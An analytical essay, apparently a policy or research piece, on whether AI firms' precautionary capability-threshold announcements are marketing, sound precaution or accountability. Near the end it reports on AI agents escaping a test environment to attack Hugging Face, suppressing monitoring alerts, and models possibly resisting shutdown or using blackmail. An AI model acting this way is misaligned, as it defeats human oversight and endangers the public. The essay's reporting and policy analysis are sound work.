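Some of these costs are smaller than they look. Security controls on a model's weights also protect the company's most valuable property from competitors. Before it had the results for Opus 4, Anthropic had already decided to put its next leading model under ASL-3. Much of the spending therefore didn't depend on what the tests showed.

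Project Glasswing's $100 million in free use is not the same as $100 million in cash, as flyingpenguin points out. Anthropic pays only for the computing. The stated value also depends on a price that Anthropic sets, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, which is five times the price of Opus 4.6. At the Opus 4.6 price, the same use would be worth $20 million. Mythos Preview may cost more to run, so $20 million is not an estimate of what Anthropic spent, but the $100 million shouldn't count in full as a sacrifice.

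A company gives up fewer sales by withholding a model if it lacks the computing power to serve many more customers. Planet Earth and Beyond refers to an OpenAI memo that describes Anthropic as short of computing power. A competitor's memo is weak evidence, but if it was right, Anthropic lost less by withholding Mythos Preview.

Claude Fable 5's safeguards inconvenienced customers when Anthropic released the model in June. They interrupted roughly 5% of ordinary queries, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and handed those queries to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. He described the range of biology questions they caught as sometimes "comically broad". Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A company interested only in publicity could have announced the danger and set its filters much more loosely. But some of the blocks do serve Anthropic commercially,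 including one that stops rivals from using Fable 5 to develop their own leading models.

Announcements also prompt calls for regulation. In their essay on Mythos Preview, Schneier and Lie called for independent auditing and mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures. They argued that a for-profit company should not be allowed to make such decisions alone. Flyingpenguin thinks regulation would benefit Anthropic and describes Glasswing as an attempt to control the rules while appearing restrained. Large companies might welcome rules that only they can afford to follow, but the rules Schneier and Lie proposed would expose the evidence that Anthropic kept private.

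### What they gained

The clearest gain is press coverage of a kind that few ordinary product launches get. Newport describes how the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman put aside the war with Iran to write about Mythos Preview and called Anthropic's decision not to release it a "terrifying warning sign".

Glasswing also introduced the model to more than 50 organisations, including some of the largest buyers of software security. Participation may have helped them fix real flaws, but it was also a free trial for customers Anthropic would want. They would have to pay for later use, and Anthropic could name them as partners.

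The gains from investors are harder to identify. *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, reports that critics noted the announcement coincided with preparations for a possible share offering that would value the company at about $380 billion. By October, Serazio wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were considering offerings worth a trillion dollars. AI companies' sales and models also improved during those six months, so the increase is very weak evidence that warnings raise valuations. The announcement's timing is also less suspicious than it seems, because a fast-growing company is nearly always about to raise money.

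These gains may come with a loss. Fortune (2026) argued in August that Amodei was making a mistake airlines had learned to avoid, because associating Anthropic with "safety" implies that the rest of the AI industry is unsafe. Airlines keep the word out of their marketing. Amodei doesn't accept that warnings are the main cause of public hostility to AI. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he blamed a long decline of trust in companies and governments, and said that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not restore it.

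The effect probably depends on the audience. A security manager who reads that a model can break into computers may want to buy it, while a member of the public may want it banned. No published study appears to measure how threshold announcements affect sales to either group.

The accusation of advertising therefore fits some cases better than others. In biology the claims are hard to disprove, but almost no legitimate customer wants help making a weapon, so the publicity can only promote a general impression that the model is capable. In cybersecurity customers will pay for the dangerous skill itself, but a false claim about Mythos Preview or Astra would be much easier to expose. The accusation fits the GPT-5.3-Codex announcement best. It concerned a skill that customers would pay for, and OpenAI used wording that outsiders could hardly disprove, while its chief executive wrote that the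 model "hits" the High level. Even then, OpenAI sent some customers' requests to a weaker model, which it had no commercial reason to do.

### Sincere warnings can still sell

The best-known reply to the critics, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), argues that the leaders of AI companies mean what they say about the dangers of AI. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligent machines in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or higher.

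His most persuasive examples are people who risked or gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions. As in the signalling example, someone with a false story would have been unlikely to do the same.

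Alexander's evidence is strong evidence that many people in the industry are truly afraid of AI, but weaker evidence about any particular announcement. Someone who sincerely fears powerful AI may be especially quick to believe that his own company's model has become dangerous. Former employees don't write the announcements, and a worry about extinction is not evidence of whether Claude Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon. Alexander calls the claim that companies are hyping their products by describing the danger "clearly false", but real fear could still help with sales.

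A warning can persuade people regardless of why someone gave it. The Straits Times cites research since the 1940s which found that an argument is more convincing when the speaker admits its weaknesses, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a danger may seem more trustworthy than one that boasts, and careful readers may become more willing to believe everything else it says about the model. It would be odd to hold this benefit of honesty against the company.

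The Montreal AI Ethics Institute places the Mythos Preview announcement in an older marketing tradition called FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. Gene Amdahl, who had left IBM to build competing computers, popularised the term in the 1970s to describe how IBM's sales staff made customers nervous about buying from anyone else. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic was raising fears about its own model. It better fits Anthropic's warning that other developers would soon have equally capable models, which gave companies a reason to accept Anthropic's help quickly.

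### Evidence that could settle the question

Internal records would be the most direct evidence of motive. They could show whether staff set the threshold score before they saw the results, who proposed the announcement's wording and whether anyone discussed the effect on sales. Alexander's record of Amodei's views in 2013 is also useful, because Amodei had no AI company to promote then. Statements that executives have made since the criticism began are less useful, because an honest company and a dishonest one would both deny that they were advertising.

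The companies already have much of the data needed to measure the effect on sales. OpenAI made its precautionary declaration about Astra 27 days before the model went on sale. If more businesses than usual contacted its sales team during those weeks, the announcement would be a likely cause, because customers could not yet have used Astra. OpenAI would need to compare the figures with those from before an ordinary launch, since people also ask about new models that nobody has described as dangerous. A large increase would show that the announcement worked as advertising, even if everyone involved was sincere.

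Outsiders can also watch how companies report results that make their models look less dangerous. Anthropic published the low Firefox figure and described Mythos Preview's failure to exploit the Linux kernel remotely, which counts in its favour. It would count for more if a company that had announced a danger later announced, just as prominently, that further tests had ruled it out. Anthropic does not appear to have done this for Claude Opus 4.

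## Are the announcements sound precaution?

A company can profit from a warning and still be right to act on it. In most of the biology announcements, companies added safeguards and told the public about a danger that nobody had shown to be real. Whether that was sensible depends on the safeguards' drawbacks, how much harm they might prevent, and how long it would have taken to find out more.

### Why companies act before they have proof

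OpenAI wrote in June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Few people would disagree, but it is harder to decide whether to act now or wait for a good experiment.

Good experiments are slow. The largest so far, a laboratory trial with 153 novices, took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out in that time, according to one of its researchers (METR, 2026). Companies usually release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing it. Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that starts on them only when a trial finds a danger won't have them ready. Money is less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million.

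There may never be conclusive proof that an AI model helps people make biological weapons. Making parts of a real weapon to measure how much a model helped would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

The METR post allows for waiting in one case. A few months of slightly higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the model's safeguards after release. That doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download. The developers of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent could have restricted those models later, so the case for acting early was weaker than for a downloadable model. But they could have tightened the safeguards quickly only if they had already built them.

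### A rule for deciding

The argument for precaution is that safeguards are justified when *p* is greater than *s*/*h*, where *p* is the probability that the model meets the threshold, *s* is the burden of the safeguards, and *h* is the harm they would be expected to prevent if the model does meet it. Without safeguards, the expected harm is *p* × *h*, and the safeguards are worthwhile when that is greater than *s*.

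If safeguards cost 1 (*s*) and a model that meets the threshold would cause harm of 50 without them (*h*), the cut-off is a probability of 1/50, or 2%. A company that thinks there is a 10% chance that its model meets the threshold should then add safeguards, even though it thinks the model is probably harmless, because the expected harm without them is 5 and they cost 1.

Realistic values are hard to find, but a survey of forecasters gives some idea of the scale. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, a mix of biosecurity or virology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), how likely it was that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future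 trial in which AI raised novices' success at laboratory work from 5% to 25%.

If such an outbreak costs $1 trillion, the extra 0.4 percentage points add $4 billion a year in expected damage. If there were a 2% chance that the model was that helpful, safeguards that removed all of the extra risk would be worth up to $80 million a year to society. But an attacker blocked by one company's model may switch to another's. If safeguards on one model prevented only a tenth of the harm, *h* would fall to $400 million, and spending $80 million would make sense only if *p*, the chance that the model was that helpful, were above 20%. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their original estimates running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

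Outsiders can therefore learn from a precautionary declaration only that the company's estimate of *p* passed some cut-off. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published that cut-off or its own values for *s* and *h*. Anthropic's uplift ratio of 2.8 and OpenAI's indicative thresholds are cut-offs for test scores, and neither company has explained what probability of real danger those scores correspond to.

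The cut-off can also fall without any change in the model, because a company that has already built its classifiers can protect its next model for less. If *s* drops from 1 to 0.2, the cut-off drops from 2% to 0.4%, and a model that did not justify safeguards in April may justify them in July. This could explain part of the difference between OpenAI's ratings of o3 and ChatGPT agent.

A company that counts only its own losses will use a much higher cut-off. If it expects to bear 2 of the 50 units of harm, it will not act until *p* passes 50%.

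The formula justifies safeguards but doesn't by itself justify an announcement. OpenAI added early versions of its biology protections to o3 while still rating the model below High, so a company can take precautions without announcing that a model has reached a threshold. The best reasons for announcing are that customers should know why a model refuses some harmless questions, and that governments and other developers may need time to prepare for similar models.

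### How much a declaration should change a reader's mind

A reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a declaration should change their estimate that a model meets a threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reader thinks 20% of new leading models meet the threshold, and that a company makes a precautionary declaration about 90% of the models that do and 40% of those that don't. Out of 100 models, the company would make declarations about 18 that meet the threshold and 32 that don't, so a declaration should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 36%.

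| | Meet the threshold | Do not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company makes a declaration | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Company says nothing | 2 | 48 | 50 |

Of the 50 models with a declaration, 18 meet the threshold, so a declaration should raise the reader's estimate that a model meets it from 20% to 36%. The model is still more likely than not to be below the threshold.

A company that uses a 2% cut-off should expect to raise many false alarms, so a false-alarm rate of 40% is not necessarily a sign of carelessness. But the more cautious the company's rule, the less readers learn about any one model from a declaration. If the company made a declaration about every model it released, a reader's estimate that a given model meets the threshold would stay at 20%. An affirmative declaration should be stronger evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 models meet the threshold, and the company makes affirmative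 declarations about 60% of those and 5% of the rest. Then 12 of its 16 affirmative declarations, or 75%, would be correct.

The lack of a declaration can also be informative. Only 2 of the 50 models without one meet the threshold, so a reader should lower the estimate from 20% to 4%. This holds only if the company would have declared that its model met the threshold. If the company never makes declarations, the estimate should stay at 20%.

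### Alerts, quiet declarations and silence

Google DeepMind has an earlier warning stage than its competitors. A model that passes one of the company's alert thresholds may reach a Critical level before its next test.

On 1 August 2025, two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT agent, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several ideas in parallel. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had enough knowledge of some weapons scenarios to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google said it needed further study to determine whether the model had reached the Critical level. It added safeguards as a precaution and withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse.

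This was effectively a precautionary declaration, and Google made it quietly. The safety section of the launch post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, mentions "planned mitigations for critical capability levels" but not weapons, and refers readers to the model card.

Google also said in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) that it could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the Critical level, but that later analysis had confirmed it had not. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have withdrawn its doubt in this way after a biology declaration.

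The withdrawal is hard to assess because Google had rewritten the threshold in September. The old version covered significant help that would substantially increase a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one covers help that would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert that Deep Think had, although it did better than Deep Think on a benchmark of DNA-assembly problems and about as well on SecureBio's virology test. Google kept the extra safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro anyway. It described the new framework as better matched to real-world harm, but did not explain how much the new definition, rather than new evidence, had changed its mind about Deep Think.

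In July 2026 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that the company had not yet reached a Critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). By then Anthropic and OpenAI had been treating their leading models as dangerous in biology for about a year. Google's models may have been less capable, its threshold may have been harder to reach, or Google may have needed less reassurance. Its published reports don't show which of these is true.

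Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks late. That spring, OpenAI also released o3 without rating it High, although o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the METR post.

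A company that makes a declaration therefore appears in headlines about bioweapons and annoys customers with its filters, while a silent company avoids both. Google was criticised in April for missing paperwork, which is a much smaller problem. A reader who went by the headlines would also conclude that Claude Opus 4 was more dangerous than o3, when the main difference may have been how cautious the two companies were.

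The penalty for declaring that a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold can't have been severe, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did so within about ten weeks. It may matter more for smaller developers, or for those that publish their models' weights and couldn't enforce the safeguards that a declaration would require.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best later evidence on the 2025 warnings comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Active Site. It tested whether AI helps beginners do hands-on biology work, which written plans and quizzes don't measure.

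In a randomized trial from June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models included Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. All the models ran without safety classifiers.

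The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants the methods. They received a list of goals and an inventory that included materials they didn't need, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

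Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The interval includes the 2.53-fold uplift that Anthropic measured for written plans with Opus 4, although the two trials measured different things.

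The interval is so wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling in the odds.

Other results slightly favoured the AI group. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers had not planned, gave an uplift of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

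The reader in the Bayes example, who reached 36% after a declaration, should lower that estimate after the trial. Suppose the threshold means doubling a novice's odds of success. The trial would miss an effect of that size 64% of the time and would find no effect about 95% of the time if there were none, so the estimate should fall to about 27%. If the threshold means tripling the odds, it should fall to about 14%. The trial is a good reason to doubt that the 2025 models met the threshold, but both estimates are still far above a 2% cut-off for adding safeguards.

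The survey's forecasters reacted in much the same way. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists overestimated the most, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their answer.

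### Why AI helped so little in the laboratory

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI outperformed experts without it on three of four computer-based biology tests. One explanation for the difference between these results and the trial's is that text can't teach manual skill. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching others, and reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to transfer a liquid correctly. The trial offers some support for this explanation, since participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

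Jia, Bostock and Mak answer in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The trial also supports their view, because five novices completed the core tasks using only the internet.

Bad advice from the models was also part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them, which requires analysis but no manual skill. The original data recorded 56 of the 77 participants as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 used the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of them succeeded.

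Of the participants who started correctly, 41% succeeded. That rate probably overstates what better advice alone would achieve, because people who started correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so the trial is much better evidence about the models that companies warned about in 2025 than about those they sell now.

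The trial may also have overestimated the danger in one respect, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. After seeing the first result, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated that year, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

### Claims that no result can refute

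A precautionary declaration is hard to prove false. The trial's null result, for example, lowered the probability that Opus 4 met the threshold, but it could not show that Anthropic had been wrong to say it was unsure.

A company could fix this by publishing its estimate of *p*. If it gave each of ten models a 10% chance of meeting a threshold and later evidence suggested that five of them did, its estimates would look too low. Parry and colleagues did something similar when they asked forecasters for numerical predictions before the trial ended and then scored those predictions. Developers could publish predictions before each uplift trial and state which results would lead them to add or remove safeguards.

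### Warning fatigue

Repeated warnings may also teach people to ignore them. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because residents soon find out whether a tornado came, while nobody may ever find out whether a declaration that a model had reached a biology threshold was a false alarm. People may conclude that it was if no attack follows, but that is weak evidence, since few people attempt such attacks and the safeguards may have stopped some of them.

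A second declaration adds almost no evidence if the company made it about a similar model for the same reasons. A reader's estimate should then stay near 36%, and treating the declaration as fresh evidence would wrongly raise it to 56%. OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5, three weeks after ChatGPT agent's, was close to being such a repeat.

Companies could reduce warning fatigue by making strong safeguards the default for their leading models and saving prominent announcements for real changes, such as moving from "cannot rule out" to "meets". Google comes close to this by putting alerts in model cards. But fewer people would then learn of an early warning, and a company could bury one that deserved attention.

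Google withdrew the label from Deep Think, contrary to a related complaint that labels are never withdrawn, although it disclosed the change in a report on a different model. Keeping the safeguards after a reassuring result can still make sense, because the company has already paid to build them and its next model may need them. But it should still publish what it has learned about the earlier model.

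### The defence from biosecurity experts

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran defends OpenAI's decision to classify the model as High without definitive evidence. She considers this the kind of caution that new technologies require. The same reasoning would have supported a High rating for o3 in April. She also gives a practical reason why precaution need not be very restrictive. OpenAI says an attacker would need to question the model for weeks or months, so the company can watch for suspicious patterns instead of blocking every potentially dangerous question. Its system allows basic science questions, gives only general answers to ambiguous ones and blocks direct requests for help with weapons. This keeps *s* low in the formula.

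Teran is less certain that the safeguards will work. She asks how well the system resists people who try to trick it, and how quickly OpenAI can catch someone who gets through. If the system fails often, *h* is smaller than it appears and there is less reason to rely on the safeguards.

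## Do the announcements make developers accountable?

Supporters of safety frameworks argue that threshold announcements let people notice and object if a company later relaxes good safeguards. The company has already published what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, so once it announces that a model has reached one, anyone can compare what it does with what it promised.

The argument works only if the promise is specific, the company can't rewrite it just before it falls due, outsiders can see whether it has been kept, and breaking it has consequences. Anthropic's framework is a good test because it scored highest in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues and the company has revised it many times.

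In February 2026 Anthropic said it had hoped the policy would make safeguards a condition of launching its models. It had also hoped that competitors would write similar policies and that governments might turn parts of them into law. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic had hoped to use its evidence to persuade others to act too. It concluded that the policy had pushed it to build the ASL-3 classifiers and had encouraged competitors to write their own frameworks. But the thresholds had not produced much agreement about the risks.

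### The promise to define ASL-4

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and committed the company to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Without such a promise, a company could end up writing the rules for its next model while under pressure to release it.

On the day Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the journalist Lovely (2025) accused the company of dropping the promise. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely wrote that Anthropic's policy at the time did not publicly define ASL-4, although the company had just announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

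Before the article came out, an Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4, which is correct, since CBRN-4 was one of them. Lovely replied that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the thresholds, and that the current policy did not include these.

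Anthropic therefore did not break the policy that applied on launch day. On 31 March 2025, 52 days before the launch, it had removed its remaining commitment to define the tests, which the launch would have made due. Lovely's complaint is fair as a criticism of dropping a promise shortly before it came due, but "did not define ASL-4" is an overstatement.

A commenter on Lovely's post suggested another defence, that perhaps Anthropic had not "reached ASL-3" at all because it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. This seems too convenient, because the promise was meant to prepare the company for models like Opus 4. But precautionary declarations do leave room for this argument. If a duty begins when a model reaches a threshold, a company that says only that it can't rule out that its model has done so can argue that the duty hasn't begun.

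The change was also hard to spot. Anthropic's version history did not mention it on the main page, so readers had to open a linked PDF that marked the differences between versions. Anthropic defended itself by saying it has a proper process for changes, but everyone in that process belongs to its own governance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

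The old text was public, so a journalist could find the discrepancy within hours and get an answer from the company. Nothing else happened to Anthropic as a result.

### Dropping the pledge to pause

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge in its old form. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's post about the new version describes a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments" but does not mention the pledge.

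The post gives three reasons why Anthropic thought the old structure would fail. Anthropic's uncertainty about the biology threshold gave it "a weak external case" for asking the rest of the industry to act. The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. The higher levels might also be impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

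Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but chose to rewrite the policy openly instead. This is a reasonable defence, because if a company knows it won't keep a promise, outsiders are better off knowing too. Pausing alone might also do little good if a less careful competitor took the lead.

The objection is that a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive, and Anthropic dropped its pledge before reaching the levels where that was likely. The new condition also makes a breach harder for outsiders to detect, because they would have to know whether Anthropic has a significant lead, which depends on unreleased models at several companies.

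Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the company's plans now appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and it grades its own progress toward them.

For example, Anthropic said in February 2026 that by 1 January 2027 it would build a way of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological classifiers. The method would at least match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. It then moved the goal to a public archive.

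Readers can see the original wording, the deadline and the date of completion, which is more than the ASL-4 promise gave them. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and decided that it had passed. If it had missed the deadline, nobody could have accused it of breaking a commitment, because the deadline was only a target.

### What the law requires

In California, breaking some of these promises can now lead to a fine. Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general enforces it.

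A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If the law had applied in March 2025, Anthropic would probably have had to explain publicly why it was dropping its commitment on ASL-4 tests.

A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state does not automatically receive that version. Its Office of Emergency Services gets only summaries of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

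The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A precautionary declaration would rarely violate this ban, since "we cannot rule it out" is hardly ever false. A developer takes more legal risk when it says that a model is below a threshold, so the ban could discourage false reassurance more than exaggerated warnings.

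Anthropic says it meets such legal requirements through public documents that include a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*. It writes that its better-known *Responsible Scaling Policy* "may serve some regulatory requirements" but is not designed to be comprehensive. If only the compliance document counts as Anthropic's framework under the law, the state may be unable to fine the company for breaking a promise that appears only in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

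Three months before the law passed, a working group convened by California's governor recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called for public disclosure, independent checks, and legal protection for outside testers and whistleblowers. Senate Bill 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, but it does not require developers to let anyone outside the company test their models, so the public still has to rely mostly on trust.

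The European Union asks developers to disclose more, but mostly in private. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company sends the EU's AI Office a full report on each of its most powerful models. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the office can ask for more. These samples belong to the fourth layer of evidence, which the companies otherwise show only to selected partners.

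Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the developer can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A European official could therefore discover that a company's private evidence does not support its announcement, but might not be free to tell anyone.

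New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also relies on published frameworks, and it requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in mid-2025, lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering bills that would have gone further than California's law by requiring annual outside audits.

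| Rules | What the public gets | Who can see more |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The framework, and a redacted report on each new model | The state gets summaries about internal use, and employees can report problems |
| EU code of practice | A summary, where the code requires one | The AI Office gets the full report, with samples from the tests |
| New York's RAISE Act | The framework | The state gets incident reports |
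| US securities law | The registration statement for a share offering | Regulators and banks before the sale, and possibly a court afterwards |

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. He brought the case under laws older and broader than Senate Bill 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

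Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. He says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping from the test environment. He calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own warnings. He notes that the company has spoken about the danger of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also cites its October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research report that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered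 the public*, 2026).

The warnings help the state show what OpenAI knew. If the company had never said its models might be dangerous, the state would have to prove from internal records that OpenAI understood the risk.

The dispute also involves private evidence. Bonta's office, which subpoenaed OpenAI in September, says the company has not answered detailed questions about other incidents and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

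OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand what happened, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot".

No court has ruled on any of these claims. The state will probably find it easier to prove that the attack happened than that OpenAI deceived anyone, because a company can warn that its models are dangerous and still sincerely believe that its tests are secure. The deception claim will depend more on the specific assurances about controls and oversight than on the general warnings.

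### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has also had to describe its thresholds to investors, who can sue if the description is wrong. On 26 October 2026 it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 pages out of more than 250 for SpaceX. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also cites the possibility that models could resist shutdown or use blackmail.

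A long document can still lack candour. Mowshowitz read the full text and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and treating the problem of controlling its models as fairly ordinary. He thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

Anthropic twice changed its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of its own research within 15 days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with the help of a bot, compares the three versions.

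| Date of filing | What Anthropic wrote about the acceleration |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold, though no current model exceeded it |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

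Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which applies here, is a doubling of the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. The doubling can be observed or expected, but AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

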